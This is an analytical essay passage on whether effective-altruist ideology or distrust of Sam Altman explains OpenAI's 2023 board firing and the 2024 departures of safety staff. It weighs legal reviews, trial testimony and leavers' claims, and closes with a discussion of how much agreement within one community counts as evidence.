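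In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, the OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla blamed ideology for the firing without making the claim conditional. He called effective altruism the directors' religion and complained about people with fancy titles who think they understand business, giving Toner's job title at Georgetown University as his example.

As Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* recounts, the news site Semafor then raised the number of effective altruists on the board to three. It said that Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo had "deep ties" to the movement, and that Ilya Sutskever, the fourth director who voted against Altman, was generally sympathetic to its views on AI. The Wall Street Journal's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, by McMillan and Seetharaman (2023), had a subheading that presented the firing as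 a sign of the movement's influence and of its view that AI must slow down. On November 26, Orlowski (2023) wrote without qualification in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism* that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts" and that OpenAI itself was founded on the movement's principles. If it was, those principles are a poor explanation of the quarrel, because Altman was one of the founders.

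Before the firing, OpenAI said that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete rejects the ideological explanation of the firing but calls this statement false, because Toner and McCauley had deep ties to effective altruism.

In a memo to staff the weekend of the firing, all four directors wrote that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to do its job. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* quotes Toner as saying, when she left the board, that the decision had been about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". The directors therefore cited distrust from the first weekend and did not invent it later to escape the charge of ideology. But they gave no examples, so people had to guess what Altman had done.

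### What ties the directors had

Before the firing, three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever) and three did not (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo). *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in Platformer, notes that the board had lost some of its business side when LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March 2023.

Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, and Toner had also been associated with the funder Open Philanthropy. Obsolete searched the movement's main web forum and found Toner's name 87 times and McCauley's 24 times.

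D'Angelo's name did not appear there. He co-founded and ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Semafor's evidence that he had deep ties to effective altruism was that he had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and repeated some of the movement's concerns about AI. None of the long-standing effective altruists whom Obsolete asked thought he was one. Moskovitz is the movement's largest donor, so the connection is worth mentioning, but sitting on the board of his software company is weak evidence that D'Angelo shared the movement's beliefs. D'Angelo also kept his seat after Altman returned, while the three others who had voted to remove Altman lost theirs.

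Roberts could not say whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, but Sutskever plainly had strong beliefs about AI. He had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, one that does not pursue human goals, and set fire to it in front of colleagues. Someone could reasonably call that ideological, but Obsolete objects that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking also worried about superintelligent machines, and nobody calls them sympathisers of effective altruism. A wider definition of the ideology would also include Altman, who in May 2023 had signed a public letter on AI risk with hundreds of researchers and other prominent figures. The belief that AI could be catastrophic therefore doesn't distinguish Altman from the people who fired him.

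A majority of the six-member board was four, so if Altman and Brockman voted against the removal, all four other directors had to vote for it. Neither Toner and McCauley nor D'Angelo and Sutskever could have removed Altman without the other pair. If effective altruism decided even one of Toner's and McCauley's votes, it was therefore necessary to the result. The vote count does not rule out an ideological explanation, but it does rule out the version in which a board full of effective altruists acted on its beliefs.

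### The WilmerHale review

Isaac (2024) reported in the New York Times on March 7, 2024, that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had gone to the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Until then, the public had heard mostly about the directors. Murati has no known ties to effective altruism.

OpenAI published a summary of its official review on its website the next day. A special committee of the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and went through more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

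The finding about the pace of development contradicts the claim that the directors were trying to slow AI down. Some of the findings suited OpenAI, because a company that sells AI products would rather announce a personal falling-out than a safety problem. OpenAI also never released the full report (OODAloop, 2024), so outsiders can't check how the lawyers reached their conclusions. But other findings did not help the new leadership. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately, and Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. If the lawyers had found that two ideologues had used complaints about honesty as a pretext, OpenAI would have had good reason to publish it.

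WilmerHale's review was more critical of how the directors fired Altman. It found that they had acted hastily and had not warned important people, conducted a full inquiry or let him respond. It also found that they had acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

Semafor had partly blamed effective altruism for this clumsiness, arguing that the movement's followers were better on message boards than in boardrooms. That is more plausible than the claim that the movement supplied the motive for the firing. Sutskever later agreed that the process had been rushed, and attributed this to the board's inexperience. But Obsolete points out that two of the four people who voted to fire Altman had co-founded multibillion-dollar companies and held senior posts in them, and that these two had only shallow ties to the movement. If inexperience was the problem,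 it was not limited to effective altruists.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

The best evidence about where the complaints came from is Sutskever's sworn testimony of October 1, 2025. He was questioned by lawyers for Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, later set up a competitor, and was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the three independent directors, and said the action he had thought appropriate was "termination." The memo's first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

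The independent directors had asked him to put the evidence together after he talked to them. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati.

The allegations went from the chief technology officer to the chief scientist and then to the directors, and the director who probably asked for the dossier was the one whose ties to the movement are in doubt. This is nearly the reverse of what the ideological account predicts. Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. Those departures explain the timing without any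 change in anyone's beliefs about AI.

Sutskever was not an ally of the effective altruists on the board either. He had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave. One section of the memo discussed an old dispute in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for not giving a clear answer, and testified that Altman should have refused outright.

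The memo is much weaker, though, as proof that Altman lied. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to. A colleague had supposedly told Murati a story about Altman's departure from a previous job, but Sutskever had not checked it with that colleague. Altman had also allegedly made a false statement in the name of Jason Kwon, a senior colleague, and Sutskever had not asked Kwon whether this was true. He said it had not occurred to him to ask because he fully believed Murati. He also said he didn't know whether the GPT-4 Turbo model had gone through the company's safety board, and that he had thought at the time he knew whether Altman supported or opposed that review but now realised he had not. He said he had learned how important first-hand knowledge is, and that second-hand knowledge is an invitation to investigate further.

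The memo supports the explanation that the directors acted because they distrusted Altman, but it leaves open how far their distrust was justified. It also raises the possibility of ordinary office resentment. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, and Murati complained that Altman undermined her. Both had a personal stake in those quarrels, so an outsider should consider resentment at least as seriously as ideology.

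### Testimony at the 2026 trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and the jury heard from all four of these witnesses. Murati's recorded testimony came first. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her saying that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he had at times deceived her and others. Yet she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify removing him. She feared the company would fall apart. Field (2026) judged in The Verge's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the documents Murati produced mostly confuse her own story.

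McCauley testified by video the next day. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", including Altman's lies, his resistance to oversight, and worries that other senior leaders had raised. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she also said that directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them.

Toner told the court much the same. In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), she attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board, rather than to a single cause. She said the process began with a conversation in which Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She had told part of this story in 2024, when *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) carried in its headline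 her remark that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. She repeated that point in court.

Sutskever confirmed the memo in court. According to Reuters, he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board and had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". Within days of the firing, he had changed sides and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. He told the court he did so to keep the company from being destroyed, and did not say he had come to think Altman was honest.

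Altman answered the next day that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Because the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest or why the directors had fired him.

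None of these witnesses was neutral. Murati and Sutskever had both started AI companies. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so he had some reason to go easy on it. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with the board. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. A careful listener would discount all of this testimony somewhat, but ties to effective altruism would be a reason to discount only Toner's and McCauley's.

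Their agreement may also be weaker evidence than the number of witnesses suggests. Toner and McCauley learned of some episodes from Sutskever, who had learned of them from Murati, so all four accounts of those episodes may rest on hers. Toner and McCauley are better witnesses to what the board was told, since directors know first-hand whether anyone informed them of a product launch. Each director can also speak first-hand about the reasons for their own vote, though people can be wrong, or less than frank, about their motives.

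### Facts in favour of the ideological account

In October 2023, a month before the firing, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a serving director. Altman confronted her about it, and there was talk of removing her. A defender of the ideological account can fairly say that Toner publicly preferred the company closer to her movement. But the dispute then turned to honesty. According to press reports that December, Altman had told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed, although McCauley had not said so. Toner also had a motive unrelated to ideology, since Altman was trying to remove her, but the record doesn't show how much this influenced her.

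The talks with Anthropic look worse. Sutskever testified that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and were excited about the idea, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", especially Toner.

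In a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes, Toner denied having made the call happen and disputed Sutskever's recollection of the other directors' attitude. According to the institute's summary, Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but in the transcript he said he didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. There is no public record of the call that would settle Toner and Sutskever's disagreement about how the directors felt.

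Even by Sutskever's account, the merger talks with Anthropic came after the firing. They would be good evidence of an ideological motive if the directors had planned the merger beforehand, but Sutskever knew only of speculation about earlier contact. The board had just lost its chief executive and was facing a staff revolt, so it needed someone to run the company. Its willingness to consider Anthropic does suggest that some directors trusted people who shared their concerns about safety. That supports the ideological account, but it is better evidence of whom they wanted next than of why they dismissed Altman.

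Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Her reply must have sounded like fanaticism to investors, but it was also a possible reading of the directors' unusual charter, which gave them a duty to humanity and not to shareholders. Sutskever told the lawyers that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with Toner, but he was sure that these were not among them. Toner's reply shows that she gave little weight to the company's survival, probably much less than an ordinary corporate director would have.

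Finally, some of the complaints were about safety, which supports the account. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the firing. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". This evidence is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety played no part.

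The two can be at least partly reconciled by distinguishing a dangerous product from a skipped procedure. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour to testify about nonprofit governance, said that if the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Directors who rely on a review need to know whether it took place. But Toner and McCauley's interest in safety reviews went beyond good administration. They thought AI might be very dangerous, so a false statement about a safety review would have alarmed them more than one about a routine business matter.

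### What the directors' worldview explains

The trust explanation fits the public record clearly better than the ideological one. The complaints began with executives who have not been shown to belong to the movement, the documents were mostly about conflicting statements and office politics, and the one outside review concluded that the pace of development was not a cause. Two directors did have ties to the movement, and ideology explains some of what happened after the firing, but it does not easily explain Murati's screenshots or the votes of D'Angelo and Sutskever.

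Ideology also doesn't explain the timing of the firing. McCauley joined the board in November 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, and served for five years in which the company released ChatGPT and GPT-4. If her beliefs about AI had been enough to make her fire the chief executive, she had better occasions to do so when those products were released. A debunking argument works only if the directors would have reached the same verdict however Altman had behaved, and the five years in which they left him in charge suggest otherwise. They fired him only after his own senior colleagues brought them a case against him in autumn 2023, though McCauley's sense that the stakes were rising may have made her readier to act on it.

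Suppose a hospital trustee lost a brother to an infection and has read every hygiene report since. She then finds that the manager has told her about inspections that never took place. Her brother's death explains why she was reading the reports, and perhaps why she wants the manager dismissed when another trustee would settle for a reprimand, but it is not evidence about whether the inspections took place. Effective altruism may have similarly made Toner and McCauley attentive to lapses that a busier or more commercially minded director would have let pass. That would explain why they took the evidence seriously, but it would not be a reason to dismiss it.

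The worldview may also have influenced how severely the directors responded. WilmerHale found that they were free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to, which left room for their values to affect the decision. The dismissal disrupted a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and a director who gave that sale more weight might have ordered an inquiry first. D'Angelo and Sutskever also voted to dismiss him, so a director didn't have to be an effective altruist to support the decision.

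Murati's position shows most clearly that the evidence against Altman did not settle whether to fire him. She supplied much of that evidence and repeated its substance under oath, but she wanted him to keep his job. She and Toner largely agreed about how he behaved and disagreed about what to do. Critics who think Toner chose badly because of her beliefs may have a point about the choice, but they would still have to answer what Murati reported.

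## What the 2024 leavers claimed and how it could be checked

In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned the same month. Superalignment's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in mid-May, and the company broke up the team. By late August nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

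Several leavers criticised the company publicly, and some were easy to connect to effective altruism. Aschenbrenner had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, and Kokotajlo had come from an AI safety organisation. But the leavers made very different sorts of claims, and their outlook matters much more when judging some of those claims than others.

### Reports, judgments and forecasts

An insider can report a fact ("My exit papers contain this clause"), judge somebody's conduct ("The company is reckless"), or forecast what will happen ("AI will probably cause a catastrophe"). A judgment of conduct combines facts with a standard of how careful a company ought to be.

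A worldview affects forecasts more than other claims because the evidence for forecasts is weak. Suppose two engineers see the same worrying test result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. The engineer who started at 10% should now put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and the one who started at 50% should put it at 75%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they end up 50 points apart because they started with different beliefs. Now suppose they start at the same 10% and 50% on whether a contract contains a certain clause, then read the contract and see the clause. They are perhaps a thousand times as likely to see it if it is there as if it is not, so both end up above 99%.

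Judgments of conduct fall in between. Two people may agree that a company tested a product for a week but disagree about whether that was reckless, and the one who thinks the product could end civilisation will want longer testing. A listener can ask separately what the company did and what standard the speaker is judging it by.

A person's worldview can influence which facts they notice and which they leave out. A factual report can also be second-hand, mistaken or a lie, but somebody can usually check it.

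| Claim | Who made it | Kind | What would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leavers had to promise silence or risk their equity | Former staff, through Vox | Report of fact | The exit papers |
| Superalignment never got its promised computing power | Anonymous sources and, in part, Leike | Report of fact | OpenAI's allocation records |
| Microsoft tested a model in India without a safety board's approval | Kokotajlo, second-hand | Report of fact | Microsoft's and the board's records |
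| OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner because of a security memo | Aschenbrenner | Report of fact, about a motive | Personnel files and testimony |
| Safety had taken a back seat to products | Leike | Judgment of conduct | The facts, plus an agreed standard |
| OpenAI was racing recklessly | Kokotajlo | Judgment of conduct | The facts, plus an agreed standard |
| AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2027 | Kokotajlo | Forecast | Time, and an agreed definition of AGI |
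| Advanced AI has a 70% chance of causing a catastrophe | Kokotajlo | Forecast | Nothing that would arrive in time |

### The exit agreements

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported on the news site Vox on May 17 that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the promise existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned, which was often worth millions of dollars. Piper had seen the agreement, and one named leaver, Kokotajlo, had confirmed publicly that he gave up his equity so as not to sign.

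Kelsey Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. Future Perfect had put Leike on its list of 50 notable people the year before, and in the article Piper counted herself among those who "care deeply" about AI going well. A sceptical reader had some reason for caution on that first day, because the public had to rely on a reporter who shared an outlook with some of her subjects, and a sympathetic reporter might quote the harshest clause and leave out one that softened it.

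OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it, he had not known about it, and he was embarrassed. None of this contradicted Piper's report of a threat, because a company doesn't have to cancel anyone's equity if the threat alone gets people to sign.

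Vox published the documents on May 22. One separation letter, signed by chief strategy officer Jason Kwon, required leavers with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep that equity. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity, which allowed OpenAI to cut a dismissed employee's stake to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". In two cases OpenAI gave leavers seven days to sign long, complicated documents. When one man refused and found a lawyer, the company told him instead that he would be shut out of future share sales, which would have left him unable to sell his stake. OpenAI then apologised again, said it would drop the non-disparagement clauses, and released former staff from them unless the clauses were mutual.

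From then on, readers could confirm that the clause existed without considering Piper's ties or her sources' ties. Even a reader who despised effective altruism could look up the 60-day condition, and OpenAI, which had the most reason to deny it, had admitted it. The public had needed to take Piper's word for five days at most. Shared ties may still explain why leavers trusted her with the papers and why she thought the story important.

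The papers did not settle what Altman knew. His signature is evidence that he knew about the provisions, but chief executives sign many documents they haven't read. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, so by his account the company knew of it some weeks before Piper's story. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about his knowledge of the practice. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his loyalties do matter on this question because no document shows what Altman knew.

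In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi collected leavers' accounts of what followed. Some of the letters they received said only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreements, which is weaker than a release. But Piper wrote that she was quite confident the company had released most people, and that about half a dozen former staff had told her so. Her willingness to report something favorable to OpenAI suggests that she wasn't only trying to damage the company.

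### The promised computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. All six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said the team never received close to that amount. According to the article, superiors routinely turned down its requests for more chips. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

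All six were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both, so the exit agreements made this claim harder to check too. Five said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. If they had coordinated their story, they would probably have agreed on this too.

The promise was vague. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation of April 2026, puts the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI was therefore still keeping its promise in the spring of 2024 under the last and most generous reading, but it then disbanded the team, which ended the chance of a large allocation in the fourth year. OpenAI's defenders could reply that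 other safety researchers in the company received the computing power instead. OpenAI has the records that would show whether they did.

A reader can assess these claims without believing in superintelligence. Even someone who thinks chips would have been wasted on the team can accept that OpenAI promised the team chips and did not deliver them.

### Leike and the back seat

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on May 17. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, a factual claim that five of Kahn's sources supported. His best-known line, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," is a judgment. He closed by urging OpenAI's employees to "feel the AGI" (quoted in Goldman, 2024), and a reader who expects nothing like AGI soon could fairly suspect that Leike's expectations had influenced that judgment.

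Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to grow with each new model. They then argued for rigorous tests of the models under development, and put much less emphasis on theories about how to control future ones. They disputed his standard for safety work more than his facts. In a later interview that Tech Brew quotes, Altman said that his "vibes" were out of step with much of traditional AI safety. OpenAI may well have been doing a good deal of safety work in the sense of testing its next product, but it had just closed the team responsible for preparing to control machines smarter than people.

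A listener who shares Altman's standard therefore needn't accept Leike's verdict. But Leike's standard came from within OpenAI, which said when it launched Superalignment that superintelligence might threaten human existence and that nobody yet knew how to control it. A critic who attributes Leike's complaint to ideology has to say the same of the company's announcement.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, another OpenAI safety team, described the same change under oath in May 2026. According to TechCrunch, she testified that people commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, and that the organisation later became more focused on products. The Mendocino Voice reported that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, and that she left because she saw no other job there in which she could do the work. Under cross-examination she accepted that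 OpenAI probably needed a lot of money, which is the company's best answer to Leike, since products pay for research. Campbell was also on the safety staff and probably shared much of Leike's standard, so she supports his judgment less than an engineer from the product side would, but her testimony that OpenAI closed the team does not depend on that standard.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Aschenbrenner told his story on a podcast in June 2024, and Zvi sets it out step by step. He says he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones, and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He says HR then gave him an official warning and told him that worrying about Chinese Communist Party espionage was racist and unconstructive.

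OpenAI later dismissed him for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier, after removing anything confidential. The company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. He also says someone told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned. He had declined to sign the staff letter supporting Altman during the board crisis, so perceived disloyalty is another possible reason for the dismissal.

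Zvi found no reply from OpenAI in the first week. In July a spokeswoman told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's security concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. These accounts only partly conflict. Aschenbrenner may have broken the rules by sharing a document, and OpenAI might still have overlooked it if he had not gone to the board. The written warning, the date of the memo and notes of the dismissal meeting could settle much of the dispute. Without them, the public has only the accounts of two interested parties. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because he would not sign the exit papers. That makes it more likely that he was sincere, but he could still have misread his employer's motives.

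Calling Aschenbrenner an effective altruist explains very little about his memo. His past work at the Future Fund ties him firmly to the movement, but the memo was about Chinese espionage, which also worries the officials who now use "effective altruism" as an insult.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

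1. No agreements against criticism of the company over risks, and no financial punishment for it.
2. An anonymous way for staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body.
3. A culture in which staff may criticise openly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

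Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and TIME counted six who withheld their names. Most of the letter is argument, which a reader can assess without trusting the signatories. They argued that AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, that the companies profit from keeping quiet, and that the law mainly protects people who report crimes, while many of the dangers in AI involve no crime. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employer when he signed, so supporters of the letter shouldn't count him as a witness to danger.

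People who took the dangers of AI seriously still disagreed about the proposal on its merits. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the fourth principle "obviously crazy", arguing that it would let safety staff publish secrets whenever they saw fit and predicting that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues included her in launch discussions even though they knew her concerns could delay a launch. Zvi, who shares the signatories' fears about AI, supported the other three principles but also thought the fourth went too far.

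A New York Times report on the letter, reprinted by the NZ Herald, noted that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism and that critics accuse the movement of promoting doomsday scenarios. That was a fair disclosure, but the report did not name those employees or say which claims their ties might affect. It covered both Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of disaster and the exit agreements. By then his ties were relevant only to the estimate, but a reader could easily have discounted both because of them.

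Casey Newton was less impressed by the letter. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he predicted that it would be a "Rorschach test". People who feared AI would feel vindicated, and everyone else would see doomers again predicting disaster without evidence. Newton had some sympathy for insiders who warn early, but complained that the signatories did not tie their fears to particular products or decisions. He found only one specific allegation in the coverage, which Microsoft had denied.

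That allegation came from Kokotajlo, who said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft (2023) had described the board as a comprehensive check before release, and its spokesman Frank Shaw responded that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Microsoft then reversed itself and confirmed to the Times that it had run the tests without the board's approval, as Zvi recounts. Before that reversal, most readers would sensibly have believed Microsoft, because Kokotajlo's information was second-hand, he expected a catastrophe, and the company that ran the tests contradicted him.

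Kokotajlo was therefore right about the central fact, and anyone who had dismissed the allegation because a "doomer" made it would have been wrong. Microsoft's admission does not confirm his further claim that the board did nothing afterwards to stop a wider release, and one skipped review does not prove that a whole company is reckless. Newton's general complaint could still be valid, though this example no longer supports it.

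Newton reported that the signatories answered the charge of vagueness by saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving more detail. OpenAI had by then promised to drop the ban on criticism, but its former staff still could not reveal what they had learned inside. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the testing organisation METR, said the threat to her equity had never affected her decisions, as far as she could recall. But she listed confidentiality among the main things that stopped people like her from criticising the companies. The signatories' explanation is believable, but somebody with nothing to reveal could give it too, and their claims still lack detail. The confidentiality problem is also a good argument for the second principle, because an independent body that could hear confidential evidence would be able to tell whether they had something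 to reveal.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Kokotajlo told the Times that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2027, and that advanced AI had a 70% chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. He had been ready to forfeit equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, so that he could speak freely. This is strong evidence that he was sincere but no evidence that his estimates are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

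In his previous job, Kokotajlo had predicted AGI around 2050, and he brought the date forward after seeing how fast AI was improving. Someone whose creed ignored evidence would not have moved his forecast by more than two decades. But he had also joined a company full of people who expected AGI soon, and they may have influenced him as much as anything he saw. On a recruitment page for Superalignment, which Piper quotes, OpenAI said it believed superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* that the public statement Altman signed that year compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kokotajlo's timing was therefore not peculiar to effective altruists, though his 70% estimate was a much stronger claim than anything in the statement Altman signed.

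The deadline in the first forecast has not passed, and even when it has, people will probably argue about what counts as AGI. A clear miss would tell us little, because about half of the events someone rates at 50% should not happen. A fair test would take many of his forecasts and check whether about half of the events he rated at 50% came true. The forecast of catastrophe is even harder to check, because he gave a 30% chance that no catastrophe would happen, and one that did happen would confirm the forecast too late to be useful.

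Outsiders can check some of the steps that lead to a forecast. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published a 165-page paper on the road to superintelligence, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) breaks down its main calculation. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used in training to grow about threefold a year, and better algorithms to multiply that by about three again. Together these make a gain of about tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years, not counting improvements in how people use the models. Anyone can compare these rates with what the companies build. Whether gains of that size will produce AGI, and whether AGI would then escape control, are much harder to check, and a forecaster's worldview can influence these steps the most. A listener who cannot judge them should treat Kokotajlo's 70% as the opinion of one informed person, and look for others who have studied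 the question but come from a different intellectual background.

### The fight over SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, also called it a project of effective altruism. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group with grants from Open Philanthropy, had co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and would have protected whistleblowers. In his newsletter *The AI PC Arrives, OpenAI Used For Disinformation* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng urged readers to speak out against it. In August Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another signatory of the June letter, publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill.

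The sponsors' funding is more relevant here than it was to the exit agreements. The bill was a recommendation based partly on forecasts of catastrophe, so voters could reasonably ask who wanted it and why, but they could also read the bill itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Supporters could answer that objection by arguing about what makes a model dangerous, but that argument would not answer a complaint about their donors.

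## How much agreement within one community is worth

Thirteen people signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A group of people who learned to think about AI from the same books and forums counts as fewer independent sources than it has members, and probability theory helps estimate how many fewer.

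### Likelihood ratios and independence

A warning's strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely people are to give the warning if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an engineer would warn about a dangerous model 60% of the time and about a safe one 20% of the time. Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds that the model is dangerous. A listener who thought the chance of danger was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. Critics who dismiss her warning as ideology are in effect claiming that she would be just as likely to give it if the model were safe. The ratio would then be 1, and the listener should stay at 10%.

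When several people warn, a listener can multiply their likelihood ratios together only if their judgments are independent once we know whether the claim is true. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) give the example of two competent jurors in *Independent Opinions?*. If the first thinks the defendant is guilty, the second probably does too, because both are responding to the same facts. That correlation is harmless because it disappears once we know whether the defendant is guilty. If the jurors still tend to agree once we know that, something other than the defendant's guilt is influencing them both.

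Agreement among safety staff isn't suspicious in itself, since competent people who looked at a real danger would also agree about it.

### Goldman's guru

Goldman listed the number of other experts who agree as one of five clues for judging an expert, but he doubted that a novice should simply count them. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

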